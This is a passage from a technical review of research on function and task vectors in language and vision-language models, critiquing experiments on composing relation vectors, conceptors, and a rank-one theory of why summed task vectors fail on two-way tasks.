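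A stricter test would remove a relation with a known vector, such as the past tense, and all its near-duplicates from the pool. Researchers would then retrain the affine map without it, build composites from source pairs such as "dance: danced", and compare the result with the removed vector. Unlike with Green's problems, they would know for certain which relation was unseen. Repeating the test for many relations would show which ones the rest of the pool can replace.

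### The missing controls

Even for a truly new relation, a higher score doesn't show that the weights contributed to the improvement. Kang and colleagues compare composites with the model alone and with other composites, always using weights from the right source pair. Three further comparisons would help separate the possible causes.

The simplest test is to inject the average of all 118 vectors. If this also raised GPT-J's accuracy on far analogies from 42.5% to about 56%, the source pair would have contributed nothing to the composite built without the map. The gain would come from whatever the basis vectors have in common.

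Shuffling the weights between analogies tests the same thing while preserving the weights' typical size and spread. For example, the researchers could complete "constellation" with the composite built from "aspirin: pain". If the prompt includes the source pair, it should still show "flock: goose", so that only the vector is wrong. The swap should clearly worsen performance if the composite carries the relation, but not if it mainly reduces the influence of associations within a domain. That reduction would still explain why far analogies improve while near ones don't.

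The third comparison uses only the basis vector with the most weight, to test whether a mixture is needed at all. The comparisons with equal and shuffled weights can only show that choosing the right mixture matters. If that vector alone did as well as the weighted sum, the method would amount to finding the closest existing relation.

Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026), in *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, added vectors for two visual attributes, such as color and size, to perform a task that involves both. As a control, they tested sums of randomly chosen attribute vectors on the same tasks. In the model IDEFICS-8B, the right sums averaged about 67% over ten tasks with artificial scenes, and the random ones about 39% (between 37 and 44% in nine of the ten tasks). The difference is good evidence that the choice of vectors matters, but comparing the right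 sums with 0% instead would have exaggerated the effect. The random sums may have done as well as they did because some include one of the right vectors. Nobody knows how well random sums perform for text composites.

The importance of equal weights also depends on how similar the basis vectors are. Kang and colleagues show the 118 vectors in a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map designed to keep similar vectors close together. In GPT-J, vectors for grammatical relations cluster together, and those for relations of meaning cluster by type. The vectors therefore differ systematically, but the plot doesn't show by how much, because t-SNE spreads out even small differences and 118 almost identical vectors could still form neat clusters. If the cosine similarity between two vectors were typically 0.5, each vector would have a similarity of about 0.7 to the plain average of the pool. If it were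 typically 0.9, each would have a similarity of about 0.95 to that average.

### Diagonal relations in pictures

New relations are much easier to identify with pictures. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Spatial Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested combinations of their four spatial vectors on the four diagonals, such as "above right". They began with OpenFlamingo-4B and later added Qwen3-VL-4B.

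Each test picture has a central object, four objects placed diagonally around it, and a sixth object some distance away. The model is given the central object's name, and the source picture shows which diagonal is meant. The test has 1,000 problems. Only the model's first answer counts, so the scoring is stricter than in the word tests.

| Model | One example | Four examples | Ten examples | Composite |
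|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-4B | 8.3% | 8.1% | 9.6% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | – | 28.7% | – | 45.1% |

For Qwen3-VL, Fu and colleagues left out ten examples because of limited computer memory. Both models do much better with a composite than with examples in the prompt, but the example prompts are weak baselines. Chance is 20%, as in the tests of single relations. OpenFlamingo's accuracy stays below 10% however many examples the prompt contains, so it has not learned the task from them, and its accuracy with the composite is still below chance. The composite may have doubled OpenFlamingo's accuracy just by making it name an object in the picture more often.

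Qwen3-VL's 45.1% is well above chance, but the model might reach it without combining two directions. Suppose the target is the object above and to the right of the central one, and the model uses only "above". Two of the four diagonal objects are above the central one, so the model would pick the correct one half of the time. A perfect vector for a single direction would therefore score about 50%. Qwen3-VL's fine-tuned vectors were correct 72.2% of the time on pictures of unfamiliar objects, and half of that is about 36%. The composite's score lies between 36% and 50%, so it is compatible with both a partial blend and the use of one direction at a time.

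The kinds of mistakes the model makes would help show whether it uses only "above" or uses both directions imperfectly. A model that uses only "above" should confuse "above right" with "above left" but not with "below right", while one that uses both imperfectly should make both mistakes. Injecting each basis vector alone would test this even more directly. In their summary for a general audience, Fu and colleagues write that the model can recognize "above-right" by mixing the vectors for "above" and "right", which is a more confident claim than these figures allow.

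In principle, Fu and colleagues' weighting suits a relation such as "above and to the right". With the vector for "above", the model should divide its probability between the two upper objects, and with "right of", between the two on the right. The object above and to the right then gets a probability of about 0.5 from each of these vectors and close to zero from "below" and "left of". Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.5 for "above" and "right of" and 0 for the other two. Fu and colleagues report no results with these weights set by hand. Comparing that composite with the one that uses inferred weights would show whether failures come from errors in the weights or from adding the vectors.

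OpenFlamingo cannot come close to this ideal if its basis vectors are as similar as the published values indicate.

| Pair of relations | OpenFlamingo | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| above, below | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| above, left of | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| above, right of | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| below, left of | 0.94 | -0.02 |
| below, right of | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| left of, right of | 0.93 | 0.14 |

Vectors this similar are likely to assign similar probabilities to the target object in the source picture, which makes the weights more equal. Even with ideal weights and equally long basis vectors, the composites for "above left" and its opposite, "below right", have a cosine similarity of 0.97 in OpenFlamingo, compared with 0.28 in Qwen3-VL. The OpenFlamingo composite for "above right" has a similarity of 0.99 to the plain average of all four vectors.

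OpenFlamingo therefore needs an equal-weight control. The control would probably score close to the composite's 16.8%, and if it did, the improvement would have nothing to do with diagonals. It might not, because a similarity of 0.97 still corresponds to an angle of 14 degrees, and Gröger and colleagues found that turning a trained vector by about that much toward another behavior can noticeably weaken its effect. If the published values describe the extracted vectors, fine-tuning may also have moved them further apart. In Qwen3-VL, the composites differ enough for the weights to matter, so its result is more informative.

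Neither model's vectors are arranged like directions on a map, where "above" would have a cosine similarity of -1 with "below" and 0 with "right of". In Qwen3-VL, "above" is almost unrelated to "below" and fairly similar to "right of". Adding "above" and "right of" is therefore more like giving the model two instructions at once than like drawing an arrow at 45 degrees. It relies on the later layers to find an object that satisfies both.

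Diagonals are still an easy kind of new relation. "Above right" means above and to the right, so the pool contains exactly the parts it needs, and each part is true of the answer on its own. Few relations between words split into parts this cleanly. No two basis relations obviously add up to the one in "kitten: cat :: spark: fire", so the model would have to find something common to several that fit only in part. Success on diagonals is evidence that combining relations works when they all hold at once, but it is little evidence about whether a relation can be approximated from others that merely resemble it.

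### Small models

All six models are small, with at most eight billion parameters. Without a composite, they score far below the state of the art, so the results do not show that composites would help the best current models solve analogies.

Within the word study, composites help the stronger models less on most tests. GPT-J gains 15.7 points on the SAT questions, while the two Llama models gain 4.4 and 6.1. On BATS, composites raise GPT-2's accuracy but lower that of the Llama models. Far analogies are an exception, with Llama 3.1 gaining almost as much as GPT-J. A larger model that solves most far analogies from a single example would have less to gain, and it might lose accuracy, as the Llama models do on BATS. This prediction is a guess based on only four models, which also differ in age and training. Testing it on larger models with public weights would take little compute, because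 the method trains only the basis vectors and the affine map.

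## What can a sum of task vectors make a model do, and what can it not?

A sum of vectors is easier to judge when researchers choose the vectors and coefficients themselves, because they know which task the sum should produce and can compare it with a vector extracted from examples of that task. The tests of composite function vectors, whose weights come from a source pair, do not include this comparison.

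### Arithmetic with fixed coefficients

Todd and colleagues ran such a test on lists of words. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model can copy the first item (Italy), copy the last (France), name the capital of the first (Rome) or name the capital of the last (Paris). They extracted function vectors for the first three tasks and combined them into a vector for the fourth:

$$v^*_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{first, capital}} + v_{\text{last, copy}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

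This should work if each vector is itself a sum of three parts: $s$ for which item to pick, $t$ for what to do with it, and $m$ for whatever all list tasks share. Then

$$(m + s_{\text{first}} + t_{\text{capital}}) + (m + s_{\text{last}} + t_{\text{copy}}) - (m + s_{\text{first}} + t_{\text{copy}}) = m + s_{\text{last}} + t_{\text{capital}}$$

The coefficients 1, 1 and -1 add to 1, so the shared part keeps its normal strength. Anything in the three vectors that doesn't fit this split stays in the result as an error.

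They did the same with seven other operations in place of "capital". Each cell of the table gives three accuracies: with ten examples in the prompt, with a function vector extracted directly for the combined task, and with the sum. Here they scored all queries, including those the model gets wrong with examples.

| Operation on the last item | GPT-J | Llama 2 (13 billion) | Llama 2 (70 billion) |
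|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 25 / 2 / 7% | 53 / 26 / 17% | 67 / 43 / 47% |
| Capitalize | 91 / 64 / 76% | 94 / 63 / 70% | 99 / 93 / 95% |
| Capital of a country | 32 / 15 / 60% | 86 / 73 / 37% | 81 / 91 / 94% |
| English to French | 45 / 16 / 6% | 75 / 32 / 12% | 84 / 13 / 17% |
| Past tense | 89 / 18 / 29% | 96 / 22 / 24% | 98 / 93 / 94% |
| Plural | 90 / 28 / 29% | 89 / 43 / 53% | 98 / 69 / 69% |
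| First letter, capitalized | 75 / 76 / 95% | 85 / 89 / 89% | 67 / 60 / 68% |
| Company behind a product | 35 / 30 / 41% | 47 / 44 / 60% | 49 / 34 / 34% |

The sum beats the directly extracted vector in 17 of the 24 comparisons, though often by only a point or two, and beats prompting with ten examples in seven. The most surprising result is for capitals in GPT-J, where the sum reaches 60%, the extracted vector 15% and the ten examples 32%. The model may be bad at this task when given it in a prompt, which would leave little to extract. If it does better on the first item of a list than on the last, the vector for "capital of the first item" would be a cleaner source for the "capital" part.

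The failures follow no simple pattern. Translation into French never gets above 17% with the sum, but the extracted vectors also do poorly there, so the problem may lie in the vectors being added. The results for capitals are harder to explain, because the same sum works in GPT-J and the largest Llama 2 but reaches only 37% in the middle-sized Llama 2, half of what the extracted vector achieves. Success in one model is therefore weak evidence that the sum will work in another, even within the same model family.

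Todd and colleagues suggest that picking a word and transforming it may rely on separate mechanisms that one vector can trigger together. That would make lists a favorable case for adding vectors. Their comparison also omits a simple alternative, injecting a "capital" vector extracted from ordinary single-word prompts. The last item of the list is closest to the point where the model answers, so such a vector might produce that item's capital without any vector arithmetic.

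### Adding attributes in pictures

Shi and colleagues combined task vectors by plain addition. They extracted the vector for each attribute from prompts with three examples and a dummy query. They tested each task on 200 items, using artificial scenes with five attributes and photographs with three. Their control with randomly chosen vectors showed that the choice of vectors matters in IDEFICS-8B.

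Two more models make the picture less favorable than IDEFICS-8B alone does. The table averages over the tasks in each group.

| Model and pictures | Three examples | Extracted vector | Sum | Random sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS-8B, artificial (10 tasks) | 74% | 69% | 67% | 39% |
| IDEFICS-8B, photographs (3 tasks) | 71% | 62% | 65% | 26% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, artificial (5 tasks) | 69% | 42% | 20% | – |
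| LLaVA-1.5-7B, photographs (3 tasks) | 68% | 61% | 65% | – |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, artificial (5 tasks) | 56% | 64% | 21% | – |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, photographs (3 tasks) | 66% | 63% | 60% | – |

On photographs, the sum does about as well as the extracted vector in all three models. On artificial scenes, it does so only in IDEFICS-8B. The failure is clearest in Qwen2-VL, where the extracted vectors work well (64%) but the sums reach only 21%. In LLaVA, three of the five extracted vectors are nearly useless, but the other two reach 81% and 95%, while the matching sums reach 22% and 27%. The paper's conclusion that vision-language models follow "the principle of additive compositionality" is broader than these results support.

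The results may also be unstable. On one artificial task, shape and color, Qwen2-VL scored 50% with summed vectors from two-example prompts and 18% with those from three-example prompts, although more examples should make the vectors better.

Shi and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the sum and the extracted vector. On artificial scenes, it was between 0.74 and 0.83 in IDEFICS-8B, but between 0.85 and 0.90 in the two models where the sums failed. So a sum can be close in direction to a working vector and still not work.

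The sum's length could be one reason. These vectors are whole residual-stream states, so a plain sum contains their common part twice. If two states of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.8, their sum is 1.9 times as long as either. IDEFICS-8B evidently still works with the longer vector, but the other two models may not. Halving the sum would be a quick way to test this, but Shi and colleagues studied only direct addition.

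They also added three vectors at a time in IDEFICS-8B.

| Attributes | Extracted vector | Sum | Random sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color, size, material | 86% | 96% | 58% |
| Shape, color, size | 87% | 90% | 56% |
| Shape, color, position | 77% | 52% | 37% |
| Shape, material, position | 57% | 62% | 43% |

The two sums without position do best. Position may combine less well because it describes where an object is in the scene, while the other attributes describe the object itself, but four tasks are too few to tell. The random sums are a demanding control because any two sets of three attributes chosen from five overlap, so a random sum of three different vectors always contains at least one correct vector.

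The answer format affects how impressive the scores are. The prompts the paper quotes have yes-or-no answers, as in "red cube → no". If all the tasks have such answers, guessing would score about 50%, and the 67% in IDEFICS-8B would be less impressive than the comparison with random sums suggests.

### Combining regions instead of points

An average keeps the center of a set of activations and discards its shape. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, keep the shape as well. A conceptor is a matrix that describes the region that a set of activations occupies, roughly an ellipsoid. They build and use one as follows:

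1. Run the model on 100 prompts with ten examples each and record the residual-stream state at the last token. The $n$ recorded states form the rows of a matrix $X$.
2. Compute $R = X^\top X / n$, which captures how far the states extend in each direction and how their entries vary together.
3. Compute the conceptor $C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2} I)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ sets how much the conceptor lets through.
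4. On a new prompt, multiply the state $h$ by the conceptor and by a strength $\beta$, so that it becomes $\beta C h$.

The conceptor filters the state without adding anything to it. It keeps a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda + \alpha^{-2})$ of the state along an eigenvector of $R$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$. This leaves the state almost unchanged along directions that matter for the task and shrinks it toward zero along the others.

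Two conceptors can be combined with a version of the logical AND:

$$C_1 \wedge C_2 = (C_1^{-1} + C_2^{-1} - I)^{-1}$$

If two conceptors each keep 90% of the state along some direction, combining them with AND keeps 82%. If one keeps 90% and the other 10%, AND keeps just under 10%, whereas averaging the two matrices would keep 50%. AND therefore preserves what both tasks use. This may not be the right way to build a compound task, because AND would filter out a direction that matters for French but not for opposites.

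Postmus and Abreu tested the AND of two conceptors on three compound tasks in GPT-J, including giving the opposite of a word in French. It did better than the average of two steering vectors on all three tasks. On French opposites, it even did better than a steering vector extracted from examples of the compound task.

These results appear only as curves, and the comparison is weak because conceptors were already much better on single tasks. For opposites in GPT-J, a conceptor reached 52.1%, an averaged state 20.5% and a mean-centred average 31.2%. For French, the figures were 59.0%, 18.9% and 34.3%. The combined conceptors may have done better because the individual conceptors were better, regardless of how well AND combines them. Averaged states are also a weak baseline, because function vectors work better. A fairer measure would be each combination's accuracy as a share of what the same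 method achieves directly.

A conceptor is also much larger than a vector. In GPT-J, it has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, about 17 million, and takes up 67 megabytes, while averaging needs only 4,096 numbers per task.

### The linear combination conjecture

These experiments show that addition often works, but they don't explain where it should fail. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, by Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), proposes a theory that predicts a definite limit. Under their linear combination conjecture, an injected task vector acts like a single example in the prompt, one that is a weighted blend of the original examples. Wang and colleagues' finding that a function vector splits into one part per example supports the idea of a blend. The predicted limit follows from the vector acting like a single example.

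The theory starts from a simplified transformer with linear attention, which lacks the usual softmax and the multilayer perceptrons. Its task is to continue a list of number vectors. Each prompt contains inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and outputs $y_i = W x_i$, where $W$ is a hidden matrix that changes from prompt to prompt, and then a new input $x$. The model has to predict $Wx$. Earlier theoretical work had shown that the best single layer of attention estimates the matrix, up to a constant factor, as

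$$W' = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad W'x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i \cdot x)\, y_i$$

In other words, it adds up the outputs of the examples and gives more weight to those whose inputs resemble the new one.

Dong and colleagues then put an empty token between each input and output, to stand for the arrow in "hot → cold". They show that the training loss has critical points, where its slope vanishes, at which the first layer writes a weighted blend of all the examples at each arrow. Leaving out constants, the blend is the pair

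$$\bar{x} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad \bar{y} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$$

The later layers treat this pair like any other example. If a researcher copies it into a prompt without examples, it is the only one there, and the estimated matrix becomes

$$W' = \bar{y}\,\bar{x}^\top$$

This matrix has rank one, so for every input $x$ the prediction $W'x = (\bar{x} \cdot x)\,\bar{y}$ is a multiple of $\bar{y}$.

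Dong and colleagues trained small linear transformers, which learned weights close to those the theory describes. Full-size language models also show some signs that fit the theory. At layer 10, each answer in the prompt draws mainly on its own example pair. At layer 12, the last arrow draws on all the answers. Injecting a task vector works best one layer later, at layer 13. The last examples in a prompt also affect the vector most, as an extended version of the theory predicts.

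If the conjecture is right, half of the function vector for capitals is a blend of answers, which would also explain why the names of capital cities score highly when the vector is converted into words. But meaningless tokens score highly for the vectors that Todd and colleagues extracted for French, so this explanation works only for some tasks.

### Why a rank-one map cannot swap two words

Dong and colleagues chose tasks that run in both directions, such as switching the case of a letter ("a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b"), because one blended example should be unable to convey them. Their proposition is that for two nonzero vectors $x$ and $y$, a rank-one matrix $W$ with $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$ exists only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$.

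The proof takes a few lines. Every rank-one matrix has the form $W = ab^\top$ for two vectors $a$ and $b$, so that $Wv = (b \cdot v)\,a$ for any $v$. Since $x = Wy = (b \cdot y)\,a$, the vector $x$ is a multiple of $a$. On any multiple of $a$, the matrix simply multiplies by the number $c = b \cdot a$. Therefore

$$y = Wx = cx, \qquad x = Wy = cy = c^2 x$$

Because $x$ is not zero, $c^2 = 1$, so $c = \pm 1$ and $y$ is either $x$ or $-x$. Conversely, $W = xx^\top/|x|^2$ works when $y = x$, and $W = -xx^\top/|x|^2$ works when $y = -x$.

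A matrix of rank two has no such difficulty. For $x = (1, 0)$ and $y = (0, 1)$, the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

swaps them. In the linear model, two suitable examples in the prompt are enough to produce it: one from $x$ to $y$ and one from $y$ to $x$.

### Two-way tasks in Llama-7B

To test the prediction in a real model, Dong and colleagues merged eight tasks with their reverses and gave Llama-7B ten examples of each mixture. Only the query indicates which direction is wanted. They compared prompting to injecting task vectors in place of the state at the arrow.

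| Task | One-way, prompting | One-way, vector | Two-way, prompting | Two-way, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 100% / 100% | 91% / 99% | 100% | 55% |
| English and French | 83% / 82% | 84% / 70% | 54% | 35% |
| English and Italian | 84% / 82% | 78% / 74% | 70% | 47% |
| English and Spanish | 92% / 89% | 88% / 75% | 64% | 43% |
| Present and "-ing" form | 99% / 100% | 95% / 97% | 80% | 41% |
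| Present and past tense | 98% / 99% | 91% / 96% | 52% | 33% |
| Present and past participle | 82% / 94% | 82% / 65% | 55% | 33% |
| Singular and plural | 88% / 94% | 78% / 89% | 76% | 51% |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100% | 98% |
| Opposites | – | – | 83% | 73% |

The case swap is the clearest result, because prompting solves it perfectly and the vector gets it right only about half of the time. The vector can lead the model to the right letter, but not reliably to the right case. Most of the other mixed tasks are hard for the model even with examples. Averaged over all eight, prompting accuracy falls from 92% in one direction to 69% in both, and task vector accuracy falls from 85% to 42%, so part of the vector's decline comes from the difficulty of the mixture itself.

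Performance stays high on copying and opposites, which are symmetric relations. Dong and colleagues match them to the two exceptions in the proposition, with copying as $y = x$ and opposites as $y = -x$. Treating opposites this way assumes that the model represents "cold" as something like minus "hot", which they don't check.

### What the limit would mean for sums

If the conjecture holds, adding task vectors does not get around the limit. Let the vector for task $k$ be the blended example $(\bar{x}_k, \bar{y}_k)$, and give it the weight $w_k$. The weighted sum is

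$$\sum_k w_k\,(\bar{x}_k, \bar{y}_k) = \Big(\sum_k w_k \bar{x}_k,\ \sum_k w_k \bar{y}_k\Big)$$

which is again one input half and one output half, or one blended example. The matrix that it produces is

$$W' = \Big(\sum_k w_k \bar{y}_k\Big)\Big(\sum_l w_l \bar{x}_l\Big)^\top = \sum_k \sum_l w_k w_l\, \bar{y}_k \bar{x}_l^\top$$

This matrix still has rank at most one. Adding the matrices of the separate tasks, $\sum_k w_k\, \bar{y}_k \bar{x}_k^\top$, could give a rank as high as the number of tasks. But adding the vectors also pairs each task's answers with the inputs of every other task. With two tasks, two of the four terms are mismatched in this way. With the 118 basis relations of a composite function vector, 13,806 of the 13,924 terms are mismatched.

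The sum of a vector for "to upper case" and one for "to lower case" should not make a model swap the case of a letter. Within the linear model, fine-tuning wouldn't help, because any vector placed at that position acts as a single pair, however it was made.

Addition has another limit, which doesn't depend on the conjecture. A sum is the same whatever the order of its terms, but applying two relations in a different order often gives a different answer. The mother of someone's spouse is a mother-in-law, while the spouse of someone's mother is usually a father. A sum of "mother" and "spouse" with fixed coefficients is the same vector in both cases, so it can lead to at most one of the two answers for a given person. The list tasks avoid this problem because the only sensible order is to pick the word and then transform it. Combining attributes in a picture also avoids it, since "red and large"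 means the same as "large and red". Unequal weights could in principle mark the order, if the later layers could use them that way.

### How far the argument carries to real models

The proof is sound for the linear model, but its conclusion is too strong for real language models. If a task vector restricted a language model to a rank-one map from inputs to answers, every answer would be a multiple of the same vector. The model could not give "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy unless the two cities had parallel representations. It also couldn't copy two different letters, because the proposition allows $y = x$ for only one pair at a time and needs a different matrix for each letter. Yet task vectors handle one-way tasks well, and in Llama-7B they copy letters with 98% accuracy.

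Cycles lead to the same conclusion. If a rank-one matrix takes Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and so on around the week, then by the argument in the proof, each step multiplies by the same number $c$, and after seven steps $c^7 = 1$. The only real solution is $c = 1$, which would make all seven days the same vector. But Todd and colleagues extracted one function vector for "next item", and with it GPT-J answered "Monday" after "Sunday", "January" after "December" and "a" after "z". Without the vector, GPT-J repeated the word or letter.

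A real model has nonlinear layers and stored knowledge after the injection point, so the vector probably only has to indicate what to look up. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis mainly concerns simplified transformers and synthetic tasks and may not capture the complexity of real ones. The theory also assumes that every token can attend to every other and that inputs and outputs occupy separate halves of the vector, though an extension relaxes the second assumption. Their demonstration of task vectors in small linear transformers is narrower still, because it used only rank-one hidden matrices. It shows that a task vector can do about as well as one example on tasks that one example can convey.

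In real models, a task vector often does better than one example in the prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama, task vectors averaged 85% on grammatical tasks and opposites, compared with 56% for a single example. The averages were 74% and 58% for translation, and nearly equal for factual tasks (69% and 70%). These results don't contradict the conjecture, because a blend of ten examples may be a better example than a typical single one. But they show that "one example" only loosely describes what the vector contributes.

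The failures on two-way tasks also have a simpler possible explanation. The prompt that supplies the vector ends in a query, and in a two-way task that query runs in one direction. If the query is a lower-case letter, the state at the arrow may already contain "answer in upper case", and injecting it would then produce upper-case answers to every query. Accuracy should therefore fall to about half of its one-way level. Averaged over the eight mixed tasks, half of the one-way accuracy is 42%, and the measured two-way accuracy is also 42%. This pattern fits the explanation, although individual tasks deviate from half their one-way accuracy by up to 14 points, so the exact match between the averages is partly luck.

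This explanation also covers the exceptions, because copying, opposites and "next item" need the same instruction for every query, while a case swap needs a different one depending on the letter's case. Extracting vectors only from prompts that end in lower-case letters would test this explanation. If nearly all the answers then came out in upper case, the vector would encode the direction of the conversion, and the rank of a matrix would have little to do with the failure. In that case, a vector averaged over prompts of both kinds, or a sum of two one-way vectors, might still fail, but the proof would no longer be the reason to expect failure.

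### Several vectors at several positions

In the linear model, the remedy is to inject more than one vector and keep them apart. Two blended examples at two positions give

$$W' = \bar{y}_1 \bar{x}_1^\top + \bar{y}_2 \bar{x}_2^\top$$

without the mismatched terms, and this matrix can have rank two. Dong and colleagues tried this in real models. A prompt with $N$ examples and a query contains $N + 1$ arrows. They extracted $N + 1$ task vectors from separate prompts with ten examples each, and replaced the state at every arrow with one of them. The table gives the average accuracy on the eight two-way tasks in the 13-billion-parameter Llama.

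| Examples in the prompt | Prompting alone | One vector, at the last arrow | One vector at every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 50.7% | – |
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The extra vectors add between 1.3 and 2.1 percentage points to accuracy. In Pythia-12B, another language model, they add less than one point at every prompt length. Accuracy is higher with them in all eight comparisons, but most of the differences are no larger than the reported spread between runs. Over all 33 tasks in Llama, they raise accuracy with four examples from 84.7% to 85.6%. Most of the improvement over prompting comes from the vector at the last arrow, which alone raises accuracy from 44.8% to 60.4% when the prompt contains one example.

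Dong and colleagues attribute the small gains to real models relying most on the last arrow. Each token can attend only to those before it, so only the last arrow can gather information from the whole prompt. Hendel and colleagues' experiment with conflicting tasks is consistent with this explanation, because a vector at the last arrow usually overrode the examples. The gains may also be small because all the injected vectors came from the same mixed task and could share a flaw. Putting a vector for "to French" at one arrow and a vector for "to English" at another would test more directly whether separate positions succeed where a sum fails.

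Some tasks may need several vectors because they consist of several steps. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2025) assembled 3,096 tasks, from translating a document to labeling parts of speech, and tested a single task vector on each in Llama-3-8B. One vector was often enough when the whole answer followed from one instruction. For example, with a vector for the imperative, the model turned "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water." But with a vector for labeling each word's part of speech, the model just repeated the sentence, although it could do the task when given examples in the prompt.

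They then studied a task with clearly separate steps, in which the model reads a description of a car and writes three facts in a fixed format, as in {"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}. They compared a single task vector at the arrow with a series of subtask vectors. For the subtask vectors, they copied the model's state at each point of the last example's answer, such as the colon before the color, to the same point of the new answer. The table gives the average probability of the correct next token over 100 test cases.

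| Next token | No vector | One task vector | Subtask vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The color | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The word "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The word "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The model of the car | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector makes almost no difference, while the subtask vectors help at every step. Tikhonov and colleagues conclude that the information missing from the single vector is in states that the model forms when it reaches each part of the answer.

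The three rows for attribute names are weak evidence for this. Those words are identical in every example, so the copied state may just contain the next word. The rows for the values are more convincing, because the example describes a different car. A state from just before "green" led the model to write "red", so it must have encoded something like "now give the color". The evidence comes from one model and one artificial format, and Tikhonov and colleagues did not try adding the three value vectors together at the arrow. Even if such a sum contained all three instructions, it would also have to encode their order, which a plain sum cannot do.

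## Do the vectors stand for the relation itself or for the way it was prompted?

Researchers usually extract relation vectors from prompts in a single format, such as English word pairs with the last answer missing. If the resulting vector stands for the relation "opposite", then French examples, multiple-choice questions and the instruction "Provide a word that is the semantic opposite" should all yield much the same vector. If they don't, each vector stands for something narrower, such as "opposite, in a list of English word pairs", and any combination that includes it has the same limitation.

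Researchers can compare the directions of the vectors, compare the attention heads that produce them, or inject a vector into a prompt with a different format to see whether it still works. These tests can give conflicting results because quite different vectors sometimes have the same effect on a model.

### Heads that follow the relation across formats

*Causality ≠ Invariance* combines all three tests. The researchers, at the University of Amsterdam, wrote 1,050 prompts for seven relations: opposites, synonyms, translation, past tenses, plurals, categories ("apple" and "fruit"), and causes and effects. The prompts for each relation come in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. The researchers ran them all on two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two of Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

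They built function vectors by choosing heads for their causal effect, as usual. They also chose heads with representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience:

1. Record a head's output at the last token of every prompt.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between its outputs for every two prompts.
3. Label each pair of prompts 1 if both show the same relation, whatever their formats, and 0 if they don't.
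4. Calculate the rank correlation between the similarities and the labels.
5. Repeat this for every head, keep the heads with the highest correlations, and add up their outputs.

A head scores high if its outputs for "opposite" are similar across English, French and multiple-choice prompts but different from its outputs for "plural". If its output depends only on the format, its score is close to zero. The researchers call the sum from step 5 a concept vector.

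In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, function vectors cluster by prompt format. Vectors from the same type of question have an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same relation produce nearly perpendicular vectors. Concept vectors cluster by relation but still partly reflect the format, with an average similarity of 0.55 within one type of question. Part of this contrast follows from the method, which selects concept heads for clustering by relation.

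The researchers tested whether the function vectors cluster by format because the multiple-choice prompts ask for a letter and the others for a word. They wrote multiple-choice prompts that ask for the word itself, and the vectors still clustered by format.

The two methods choose mostly different heads. Their top five have no heads in common in any of the four models, and their top 20 have at most four. The paper concludes that the mechanisms that drive the model's answers are separate from those that represent the relation abstractly. The lack of overlap in the top five is weak evidence for this, because two random sets of five from the smaller Llama's 1,024 heads would almost never overlap. In that model, the two top-100 lists have 28 heads in common, compared with about ten expected by chance. Heads that affect the answer are therefore more likely than others to follow the relation.

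### Steering within and across formats

To compare how well the vectors steer, the researchers wrote prompts that mix three examples of one relation with two translations into French, then tried to steer the model toward the first relation. For example, after a prompt that mixed opposites and translations, the 70-billion-parameter Llama completed "salty" with the start of the French word "sale" 49% of the time and with "sweet" 2% of the time. The table shows which token each "opposite" vector made more likely, and by how many percentage points.

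| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from English examples works best. The one from French examples steers the model toward what look like the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice prompts mainly makes it open a bracket. Concept vectors steer the model toward "sweet" in all three cases. Across relations and models, function vectors generally have the larger effect when the formats match, and concept vectors have a more consistent effect when they don't.

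In another test, the mixed prompts were in Spanish, and concept vectors from English examples made the model more likely to give the Spanish opposite. So it seems that the vectors strengthen the "opposite" relation and the prompt determines the language of the answer.

However, concept vectors have almost no effect on zero-shot prompts. They can strengthen a relation that the prompt already shows but can't introduce one, so they can't replace function vectors. The function vectors in this study were also built from far fewer heads than usual. For steering, the researchers used one to five heads, depending on the model, while Todd and colleagues used up to 100 in a model of similar size. A vector built from more heads might depend less on the prompt's format.

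### Perpendicular vectors with a common part

Two nearly perpendicular function vectors can still contain the same relation. Suppose that the vector for relation $i$ in format $k$ is a sum $r_i + f_k$, where $r_i$ represents the relation and $f_k$ the format, and that all these parts are perpendicular to one another. If all relation parts are equally long and all format parts are too, the cosine similarities are

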